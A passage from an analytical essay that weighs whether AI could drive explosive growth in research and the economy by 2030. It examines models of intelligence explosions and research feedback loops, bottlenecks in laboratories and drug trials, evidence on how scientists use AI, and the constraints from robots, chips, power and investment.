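MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. In the example above, a century of ordinary growth raises technology 3.8-fold. Fitting that into a decade requires growth of 13% a year, so research effort would have to jump tenfold and then climb to about 550 times its starting level by the end of the decade. If λ is 0.5, it would have to reach about 5,500 times that level.

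Those are large numbers, but small compared with the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse start from. They estimate that the thinking done by AI models grows more than twentyfold every year, as Forethought summarises in its newsletter. The estimate is based on four trends: more efficient training, better methods for improving models after training, larger training runs, and more computing power for running the finished models. At twentyfold growth a year, AI thinking would grow from 1 to 550 times the human total in little more than two years.

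The conclusion would hold even if the trend slowed considerably. Forethought writes that at half the present rate of improvement, AI could still overtake all human researchers and then grow by another factor of a million within a decade. Half as many doublings per year would mean growth of about 4.5-fold a year, or roughly three-million-fold over ten years. According to the post announcing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a century's worth of progress in a decade would remain likely even if AI did not improve itself, developers stopped adding computing power and algorithms improved more slowly.

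All this applies only once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. Before then, running more copies helps much less, because if one copy cannot plan an experiment, a thousand copies cannot either. Even in AI research, where agents have the most practice, OpenAI's agents fail at most tasks of half a day or more. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once also applies outside AI, so multiplying the amount of thinking by a million may help little more than multiplying it by a thousand.

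Another objection is that MacAskill and Moorhouse's twentyfold figure counts only thinking, while research effort also includes equipment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data, and that whether more computing would help with this depends on the field. If the amount of equipment grows slowly, total research effort could rise far less than AI thinking does.

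The slogan also makes the timing sound more definite than it is. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". If it began in January 2029 and ran at the full 13% a year, technology would advance by about 14% by the end of that year, and most of the century's worth of progress would come in the 2030s.

### How research sectors feed one another

MacAskill and Moorhouse largely extend existing trends. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, instead ask when research effort would keep growing by itself. They model the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of others. Better chips run more AI, which can then work on algorithms, the next chips and everything else. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays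 for more research and computing. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if the technological and economic loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

The four economists explain in World Commerce Review that the condition depends on a few numbers: labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. If AI performs the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold is only 13%. Automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the steady growth rate.

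A stripped-down calculation with rounded values gives an idea of where so low a figure comes from. Suppose the total labour that AI can supply grows by 1%, the number of people stays fixed, and AI performs a share f of the tasks in every sector. Research effort then rises by f% in each field, with these results:

- Chips improve by 5f%, because the past return to chip research is about 5.
- AI software becomes f% more efficient, at a return of about 1.
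- In the rest of the economy, technology rises by 0.3f%, and automated production adds 0.6f% if labour earns 60% of income. The extra output pays for more capital, including chips, which raises output again, until the capital stock has grown by 1.5f%.

AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software, so the three gains add up to 7.5f%. The loop sustains itself if this total is more than the original 1%, which happens once f exceeds 13%. The paper's own model is more detailed, but this sum shows how much the result depends on chip research, which contributes two thirds of the total. If the return to chip research fell from 5 to 1, as it might when chips approach physical limits, the threshold would rise from 13% to 29%.

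Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the simulation reaches a singularity, a point at which its equations give infinite output. No real economy could reach that point, so the result is better read as a sign that growth would hit limits the model leaves out.

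The rounded values show why 5% can matter so much. Full automation of software contributes 1, chips contribute 0.25 and the rest of the economy 0.075, for a total of 1.3. Software research alone would be right at the threshold, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to push growth over it. But if the return to software research were 0.5, the low end of Eth and Davidson's range, the total would be about 0.8 and the acceleration would die out. The result therefore depends on the same disputed number as the feedback loop inside AI laboratories.

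It depends even more on an assumption about how tasks combine. The model uses a standard formula called Cobb-Douglas, in which more of one task can always make up for less of another. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in some field, and its labour on them grows a millionfold. Under Cobb-Douglas, the field's research effort doubles. If every project instead required all its tasks to be done in sequence, doing 5% of the work instantly would speed up the project by about 5%.

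Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important, and write that they would make AI-driven growth trail off, because extra AI labour would matter less as it became abundant. They also show that explosive growth remains possible if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to offset this. But the six-year figure comes from what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which leaves out bottlenecks. They add that an economy just above the threshold might need many decades to reach the singularity.

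The six years also begin only when AI has taken over all software research. If that had happened at the start of 2027, the singularity could still come as late as the end of 2032. Growth would rise well before then, but the simulation does not support a singularity by 2030.

### What research needs besides thinking

The remaining human and physical tasks limit research more in some fields than in others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) provides a way to compare fields. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

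Take the case in which bottlenecks are strongest, where every project needs all of its tasks and they follow one another. If AI does a share s of the work and does it p times as fast as people, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/p)

If AI could do only half the work of research, even infinitely fast AI would only double the speed of research. AI that worked at just ten times human speed but could do 90% of the work would make research more than five times as fast. In a field with such strong bottlenecks, AI that can do new kinds of work speeds up research far more than AI that is better at the work it already does. Jones calls the gain from smarter AI the "marginal returns to intelligence", and in these fields it soon becomes small.

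Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which Jones led with Johannes Hermle and Lukas Althoff, estimates possible gains by field. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that broad use of AI's current abilities could double research output in some fields. If AI did all the work that needs no physical activity, output could rise up to fifteenfold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the largest gain could be sixteenfold and that the doubling from current technology could come in computational fields.

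In the strict formula above, where AI takes no time, a fifteenfold gain leaves about 7% of the work for people and machines in the physical world. A gain of three or four times leaves between a quarter and a third. These shares are only a way to interpret the scenarios, but they show how much a modest amount of laboratory work can limit the gain.

The scenarios also describe research output, which can grow much faster than technology improves. Suppose AI took over all nonphysical work in January 2027, raising a field's effective research effort 3.5-fold. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology in that field would be 13% higher by the end of 2029, compared with 4% on the old trend. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in large estimates, though to its credit, its figures for laboratory sciences are much lower.

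In a survey of researchers who actively use AI, about 40% thought that models would conduct entire projects without human direction by 2030. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) expect human judgment to remain indispensable for forming explanations, understanding context and weighing trade-offs, especially where data are scarce. In their account, better AI raises a field's productivity more when more of its scientists are expert at using it, so a lack of training can limit the gains even where the models are good enough.

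### Mathematics and biology

Mathematics has almost none of these physical limits. A mathematician needs no samples or patients, and software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. One of the most ambitious results, a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, did not follow the standard procedure for the release, according to The Next Web.

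Even after Lean confirms that a proof's conclusion follows from its premises, mathematicians must still judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant and whether anyone needs the result. Reading one difficult manuscript carefully can take months, so 722 of them could occupy specialists for a long time. Still, in no other field has AI been shown to do so much of the work from question to answer. Since late 2025, the number of preprints (papers posted before peer review) has also risen more sharply in mathematics and statistics than in experimental fields.

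Scientific problems that come down to exact calculation may follow the same course. The physicist Matthew Schwartz built a toolkit for such calculations after letting Anthropic's Claude look for problems that suited Claude. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Claude found uses for the same methods in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these first connections were correct but of little scientific interest. They became useful after Schwartz brought in specialists who knew what researchers in their fields wanted to find out. AI reduced the effort needed to produce answers, and choosing the questions then took up more of the remaining effort.

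Biology offers a less clear case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the discovery was new. Credit is also much harder to establish in biology than in mathematics, because a biological discovery may rest on years of unpublished laboratory work, whereas a proof can be checked without knowing where it came from.

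Better AI reasoning cannot speed up much of that laboratory work. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman agrees that AI helps with searching the literature, forming hypotheses and analysing data, but argues that these tasks don't determine the pace of most biomedical research. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, if the application succeeds. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and cells need time to grow.

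Blekhman's examples, however, include both institutional and biological delays. If a funding agency takes a year to decide on a grant, a government that wanted faster research could change that within months, but it could not make cells divide faster. Researchers can get around some biological delays by running many experiments in parallel, or by using a good model to skip experiments that are likely to fail. These methods take money and equipment, but they mean that slow experiments need not make discovery equally slow.

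### Drug trials and automated laboratories

Drug development shows how long the physical and institutional steps take. In the United States, a drug that enters human trials needs 10.5 years on average to reach approval, according to an analysis of development programmes from 2011 to 2020 by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group:

| Stage | Main purpose | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
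| Phase 1 | Test safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | See whether the drug seems to work | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | Confirm benefits and risks in a large group | 3.3 years |
| Review | Regulator examines the evidence | 1.3 years |

Finding a candidate drug and testing it in animals usually takes several years before the first trial, and AI can shorten this part most easily. But a drug that entered trials in January 2027 would, at the average pace, be approved in mid-2037. Even if AI made discovery instantaneous and regulators approved every drug the day they received the application, trials would still take more than nine years.

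Development can be faster than the average. Pfizer and BioNTech took less than a year to bring a Covid-19 vaccine from design to emergency authorisation in 2020. They overlapped the phases of testing and had guaranteed buyers. Because they ran the trial during an epidemic, they could recruit tens of thousands of volunteers and quickly learn whether the vaccine worked. Few diseases offer such conditions. Doctors have to follow patients for two years to find out whether a drug slows dementia over that time.

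AI could also make trials more productive without making them shorter. Only about 8% of the drugs that enter human trials reach approval, so developers spend most of their trial budgets on failures. In a 2024 analysis, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found that drugs discovered with AI had succeeded in 80% to 90% of phase 1 trials and about 40% of phase 2 trials. If they kept up those rates and did as well as other drugs afterwards, about 18% would reach approval, which would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials. However, the sample was very small, and the drugs did about as well as usual in phase 2, where most drugs fail because they do not work.

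One of the best-tested examples is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging for a disease that normally only gets worse, but the trial was too small and short to show how well the drug works or how safe it is.

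AI also seems to help least with the most original drugs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites studies in which AI speeds up discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and for firms that know the field well enough to reject false leads.

Automated laboratories address the physical limit directly. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that it had made no new materials, because the software had misread some of the measurements and others matched known compounds. The robots still worked far faster than people. The dispute was over whether the lab had identified its products correctly, and better AI might well improve that. But this kind of laboratory is built to heat powders in furnaces, and research on proteins, batteries or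 mice would need different ones.

### What scientists use AI for now

In practice, scientists tend to use AI for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When looking for a direction, scientists often asked for suggestions, but they usually supplied the specific question themselves. They followed up about a third of requests by asking ChatGPT to explain, check or revise its output, and did so more often for tasks that needed more expertise.

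Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) reports that 251 scientists surveyed for the same study thought they finished research tasks about twice as fast with ChatGPT, and programming about three times as fast. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers. Nearly all (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and about half thought some discoveries would come three to six years sooner.

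These are opinions from people who had signed up for a free AI service, and OpenAI, which runs the service, did the study. Doubling the speed of tasks done with ChatGPT also doesn't double the speed of research. If those tasks took up half of a scientist's working time, the scientist's work overall would go 1.3 times as fast.

Scientists do not necessarily use AI where it would help discovery most. Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that in the 207,049 research sessions Anthropic analysed, scientists used Claude most for work it already does well, rather than for the problems they call hardest. This makes sense for each scientist, because an unreliable assistant can waste more time than it saves on a hard problem. For research as a whole, it means AI mostly speeds up the steps that were already going fairly well.

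Biologists who tried Claude Science, a research assistant that Anthropic announced in June 2026 with more than 60 connections to scientific tools, had a similar experience. In The Scientist's *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, they say it sped up their analysis but made errors that they had to catch.

Scientists who use AI publish more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which scientists with detectable use of language models posted 36% more papers per month on arXiv, a preprint server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The increase was 53% on bioRxiv, which serves biologists, and 60% on SSRN, which serves mainly social scientists. Some of this may reflect which scientists choose to use AI. Faster writing, which doesn't add to the discoveries in a paper, could explain much of the rest, especially for authors whose first language is not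 English.

### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Scientists could even publish more papers but make less progress if the papers concentrate on the same subjects. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (2024), by Hao and colleagues, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise papers whose authors had used AI as a research tool, then compared those papers with the rest.

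*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) summarises a study in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who didn't. But AI-assisted work covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI drew research towards areas that already had plenty of data. In *Uuring*, an article by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, study co-author James Evans compares scientists to herd animals. He says popular problems lead them to build large datasets, which make AI easy to use and attract still more researchers.

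A 4.63% narrower range would hardly offset a threefold rise in output if the rise were real, but the comparison cannot show that AI caused either one. Ambitious scientists in well-funded fields are more likely both to adopt new tools and to publish a lot. Most of the papers also involve older forms of machine learning, so the results are weak evidence of how current models affect science.

The more worrying possibility is that crowding grows with the use of AI. If thousands of teams ask similar models what to investigate, many will get similar answers, and more of their work will overlap. In the ideas production function, this means a lower λ. If β stays at 3 and λ falls from 1 to 0.5, the gain from a tenfold jump would be about 6% by the end of 2029 instead of 31.5%, although part of that difference comes from a lower starting growth rate.

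AI can also open up neglected subjects. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that after AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, began predicting the shapes of proteins, research increased on proteins with previously unknown structures, relative to those with known structures. Bazzichi and colleagues cite this finding as evidence against a general narrowing of research. It suggests that AI's effect depends largely on the kind of tool. A system that supplies missing data makes neglected subjects easier to explore, while one trained on the existing literature may lead researchers back to subjects others have already covered.

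Competition between firms could also speed up or slow down technological progress. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms choose between combining closely related ideas, which usually works but brings small gains, and combining distant ones, which often fails but can bring large gains. AI makes distant combinations easier, so at first firms try more of them. But as AI takes over more research tasks, rivals also innovate faster, so each invention is profitable for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms therefore turn to small, safe improvements. Technology may still advance faster because these improvements come more often, but in some of the simulations progress slows because each one adds so little.

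## What capital accumulation can add

Output could grow faster even if invention did not speed up. In Solow's model, investment alone eventually stops raising output because each additional machine has fewer workers to run it. Machines that could do the workers' jobs would remove that limit. Firms could build both the equipment and the machines that run it, then use part of the output to build more of both.

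### Growth when machines do all the work

Suppose machines can do every job, including the job of building machines, and technology stays as it is. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much. Each year people invest part of the output in new machines while some old ones wear out, so output and the stock of machines grow at the same rate:

growth = (saving rate × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

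Trammell and Korinek (2023) use this equation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of economists' work on full automation. They describe output per unit of capital as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

Output today is about one third of the value of the capital stock. If new machines yielded no more per dollar than today's capital, full automation with a saving rate of 25% and depreciation of 5% a year would bring growth of 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or 3.3%. That is fairly ordinary, although growth would no longer depend on new workers or new ideas. If a machine instead yielded twice its cost each year, growth would be 0.25 × 2 − 0.05, or 45%, and output would double in under two years.

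Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so the last column of the table uses depreciation of 25%, which fits a working life of about four years:

| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth with 5% depreciation | Growth with 25% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3.3% | −16.7% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 0% |
| $1.40 | 30% | 10% |
| $2.00 | 45% | 25% |

Saving more would not make up for unproductive machines. If each dollar of capital produced $0.33 of output a year and capital depreciated by 5% a year, annual growth would stay below 30% even if people invested everything they produced.

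If the machines were productive enough, growth could jump immediately. The United States produces about $33 trillion a year. Investing a quarter of that, about $8 trillion, in machines that yield twice their cost each year would raise output by 45% within a year, after subtracting the loss from old capital wearing out. But nobody could buy $8 trillion worth of AI systems today. US spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, according to the economist Jason Furman (2026) in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. If that equipment also yielded twice its cost, each year's spending would add about 5% to national output.

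Present data centres seem to yield far less. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon and Google sold about $77 billion of cloud services and invested about $127 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The comparison is rough because much of the new equipment is not yet earning anything, customers may gain more than they pay, and cloud sales include ordinary computing. People who expect fast growth are also counting on future AI. For example, a system that cost $15,000 and did work worth $60,000 a year would yield four times its cost each year.

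Output per dollar also depends on how much of the work machines can do. If people must still do some of it, each added machine yields less than the one before, which is Solow's problem again. Economists who accept the equation can therefore reach growth estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

### When population grew with output

For most of history, people filled the role that machines would fill in this equation. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a loop in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children as output rose. Growth in the leading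 economies then stopped accelerating and settled at about 2% a year per person.

AI could restore the feedback loop because economic output could fund more AI systems, much as it once supported more people. Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain. He offers little support for a speedup before 2030, and for near-term predictions he puts more weight on the record of steady growth since 1900.

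Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, thinks 30% annual growth is very unlikely. He objects to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so could again. Ancient growth was close to zero, so the size of the past increase depends almost entirely on which tiny starting number one picks. History shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly rule out 3% growth. This is a good argument against calling 30% growth impossible, but it gives no reason to expect growth that fast.

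Jones also doubts that more machines would keep producing proportionally more of what people want. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but doubling the number of cars would not shorten anyone's commute, and the extra traffic might slow everyone down. Making travel much more productive requires inventing a faster way to travel. Firms then have to build it, while existing airlines' owners and pilots try to protect their investments and jobs.

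Davidson answered that output could rise a great deal without new kinds of goods. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI could also provide medical advice, teaching or legal help with little new infrastructure. Jones responded that poor countries mostly lag because of bad government, corruption and conflict, and that Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. He granted that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it.

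### Three arguments for growth above 30%

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives three reasons why economic growth could pass 30% a year once AI can replace most human labour.

Their strongest argument combines the effects of capital and research. If machines do all the work, 1% more capital produces 1% more output. Spending 1% more on research also raises technology by about 0.32%, based on Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy. Output therefore rises by about 1.32%, which allows a larger increase in capital and research spending in the next round, and growth keeps accelerating. This would still happen if 1% more capital raised output by just 0.7%, because the two effects would add up to about 1.02%, and they only have to exceed 1%.

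A second argument leaves out new technology entirely and considers only how fast the number of AI workers could grow. In a standard growth model, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 25%, growth can reach 30% only if an AI worker costs no more than about $21,000. The estimated cost is $15,000, assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 calculations per second and that AI software is as efficient as the brain. But estimates of the brain's computing speed vary widely. At 10^16 calculations per second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save their entire income for growth to reach 30%.

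The $15,000 also excludes the cost of a robot body. Industrial robots cost about $100,000 each, according to the cited source. If every AI worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83%. Much cheaper robots would lower that rate, as would cheaper computing, and hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. For now, the calculation mainly supports the case for rapid growth in work that AI can do on a computer.

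The remaining argument is that automation could cause a single large jump in output. Suppose AI did 90% of all tasks at almost no cost, and the people and equipment it replaced moved to the other 10%. With moderately strong bottlenecks, output would rise 100-fold. Spread over ten years, that would mean growth of 58% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu are less confident in this argument, partly because it assumes practically unlimited AI labour, while they estimate that all the world's computing hardware could simulate at most 100 million workers. The jump could also take so long that growth never reached 30% in any year.

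The result depends heavily on how severe the bottlenecks are. In his exchange with Davidson, Jones calculated that AI with infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income per person by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase, using what he took to be a standard value for how easily one task can substitute for another.

Erdil and Besiroglu admit that more workers need not make anyone richer. If the world's population doubled, output might double too, leaving income per person unchanged. To raise incomes, AI workers would have to produce more for each human consumer, which raises the problem Jones describes with cars. Erdil and Besiroglu see about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth, but by the end of the century rather than the 2020s.

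### Automating production or automating research

Automating production alone would sharply raise growth under nearly all the assumptions that Trammell and Korinek consider, even if land and other natural resources stayed scarce. Suppose technology improves by 1.3% a year. When capital earns a third of income, as it does now, long-run growth in output per person is about 2%. If machines replaced all labour, and natural resources kept a 5% share of income, capital would earn the other 95% and long-run growth would be 26%.

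This is much faster because each gain in technology also raises output, some of which is invested in more capital. At present, there are soon too few workers to use the extra capital, so growth ends up at only 1.5 times the rate of technological progress. With full automation, it would be 20 times that rate, because natural resources, with their 5% share, would be the only constraint.

Automating research alone might do much less. Machines could design new products, but production would still need people, and the capital available for research would grow only as fast as the output those people produced. Using Bloom and colleagues' estimates, Trammell and Korinek find that automated research would raise long-run growth by only half, for example from 0.33% to 0.5% with a workforce growing by 1% a year.

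A burst of progress could still come first. If AI software matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That number could grow quickly for years before a shortage of labor to build chips became a serious limit. Automated research might also speed up the development of the robots needed to automate everything else.

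The leaders of AI companies mostly emphasise research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that this emphasis is wrong. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises their historical evidence, including an estimate that R&D has contributed only about 20% of growth in labour productivity. But such estimates attribute growth to capital even when it also depended on technology. In Solow's model, capital would have stopped accumulating long ago if technology had not improved.

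Erdil and Barnett have a stronger argument about the order in which AI will automate jobs. Besides reasoning, research takes initiative, work with images and objects, and the ability to keep a long project coherent. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs, which are worth far more in total than research. This argument fits a chemist's laboratory work well, but it fits AI research less well because researchers do nearly all of it on computers and can often test the results automatically. Companies could automate much of AI research before AI is able to run a warehouse.

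To speed up growth before 2030, broad automation would have to start with office work. AI can spread through offices over existing networks, while automating factories, building sites and hospitals would require a great many robots.

### Robots that build robots

Forethought calls the physical version of this loop an industrial explosion, in which robots would build factories, power plants and chips that would be used to produce more robots. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how it might begin with car factories switching to robots, as American ones switched to military aircraft after the outbreak of the Second World War. Today's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and after such a switch they might make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year.

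80,000 Hours, using a model from Epoch AI, reports that a general-purpose robot costing less than $10,000 would be enough for growth of 30% a year. If the robots also did useful research, growth would keep accelerating until it was limited by the time needed to reproduce the whole industrial system, including solar panels, chip factories and robots. Fruit flies can reproduce a brain and body in about a week, which suggests that physics allows very fast reproduction but doesn't show how to build a factory that could do the same.

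Robot production is far below those numbers. Companies installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most are arms that repeat a few movements. The research firm Omdia counted only about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. To reach 100 million a year by 2029, humanoid production would have to grow tenfold every year. If it tripled every year, it would reach about one million, fewer than one robot for every hundred workers in the United States.

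Converting car factories would also not solve the hardest problem, which is designing a robot that can do most physical jobs. No company yet sells one. If a good design appeared in 2028, its makers would still need motors, batteries and robotic hands in quantities that no supplier now produces. An industrial explosion is therefore much more plausible in the 2030s than before the end of 2029.

### What firms can build by 2030

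Companies are already investing heavily in computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion for the full year. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. SpaceX plans to spend another $278 billion that year, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

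This spending has rapidly increased the amount of computing available. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by more than 200%. Estimates of how quickly the stock of AI chips doubles range from every ten months, for Nvidia chips over six years, to every seven months since 2022, a figure cited by World Commerce Review. If these rates continued from early 2026 to the end of 2029, the stock would multiply by 28 at the slower rate and by more than 100 at the faster one. On Trammell and Korinek's assumptions, that would be enough for 280 million to 1.2 billion virtual workers, if the software were as good as the brain.

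Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in investment, chips and energy can feasibly continue through the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power.

Power may be the hardest of these to expand quickly. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that all data centres together used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 by 2030. If the chip stock grew 28-fold and each calculation took a quarter of today's energy, AI chips would need seven times as much power. Either the agency's projection is much too low or the growth in chips will slow. Colossus 2, the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, draws about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor.

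Memory is also scarce. AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In December 2025 Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of some major customers' demand. It expected its first new factory in Idaho to produce chips in mid-2027 and its New York site in 2030.

Some of the infrastructure AI needs takes much longer to build than the rest. Elon Musk's company xAI put the first Colossus data centre into an empty factory in 122 days. The chipmaker TSMC began volume production at its Arizona factory more than four years after announcing it. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that US power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from their request for a grid connection. Anyone who wants ordinary chip factories or grid power in 2029 therefore has to begin well before AI can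 help. Data-centre owners can shorten the wait for power by installing their own gas turbines, if they can get them.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between starting a project and using it. It estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows 2.2-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 2.9 years. Adding a year to that would slow growth to about 1.8-fold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. These delays would slow growth in the stock of chips long before stopping it.

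Some delays already show in the investment figures. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Local opposition has also led developers to cancel some projects. Developers can move to another site, but they need new permits and a new grid connection.

Construction outside computing is falling, though a general speedup would need it to rise. Furman finds that US private investment other than data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on new factories fell by 22% after adjusting for construction costs. This may partly reflect the end of an earlier boom in subsidised factories. Still, if AI started producing large numbers of useful designs in 2028, industry would need to reverse this decline quickly to manufacture them.

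### Running out of GDP

Even if suppliers could deliver all this equipment, the size of the economy could limit AI spending. The economist Basil Halperin, who worked with Davidson on the network model of research, has raised this possibility. AI spending can grow much faster than GDP while it is a small share of GDP, but not once it is a large share.

The table starts from the $840 billion that Furman gives for US data centres and assumes growth of 80% a year, close to the recent pace at the four large companies. GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation:

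| Year | Data-centre investment | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.8 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 7% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 13% |
| 2030 | $8.8 trillion | 22% |

If data-centre spending stayed on trend, by 2030 it would take up more of US output than all other private investment does today. Americans would have to consume less, build far fewer homes and factories, or borrow heavily from abroad. The trend could continue only if AI made the economy grow much faster and the extra income arrived before the spending became unaffordable.

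AI would have to earn a large income well before 2030 to justify this investment. Investors who expect equipment to last four years and want a 10% return need about 32 cents a year for each dollar they spend. In this example they would have spent about $10 trillion from 2026 to 2029, so AI would have to earn them around $3 trillion a year, or 8% of GDP, after paying for electricity and staff. The required income would be somewhat lower because buildings last longer than chips.

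In a working paper, Jonathan Wachter and a co-author turn this reasoning around and work out what investors must believe. For the latest investments just to break even, productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. That figure reflects what investors expect, and they have been wrong before, about railways and telecoms. The economist Servaas Storm expects them to be wrong again. He argues that adding more data and chips will not produce the general intelligence the industry is betting on, and that companies will not earn back what they have spent.

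Companies are already nearing the limit of what they can finance from their own income. In the first nine months of 2026, the four largest invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in operating cash, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over. Alphabet, Google's parent, now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion. The four lost about $900 billion of market value in one day after reporting their third-quarter results, Business Standard reports. They can still borrow a great deal, so spending could keep rising for another year or two. After that, its growth will depend much more on what AI earns.

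### Spending on data centres and technological progress

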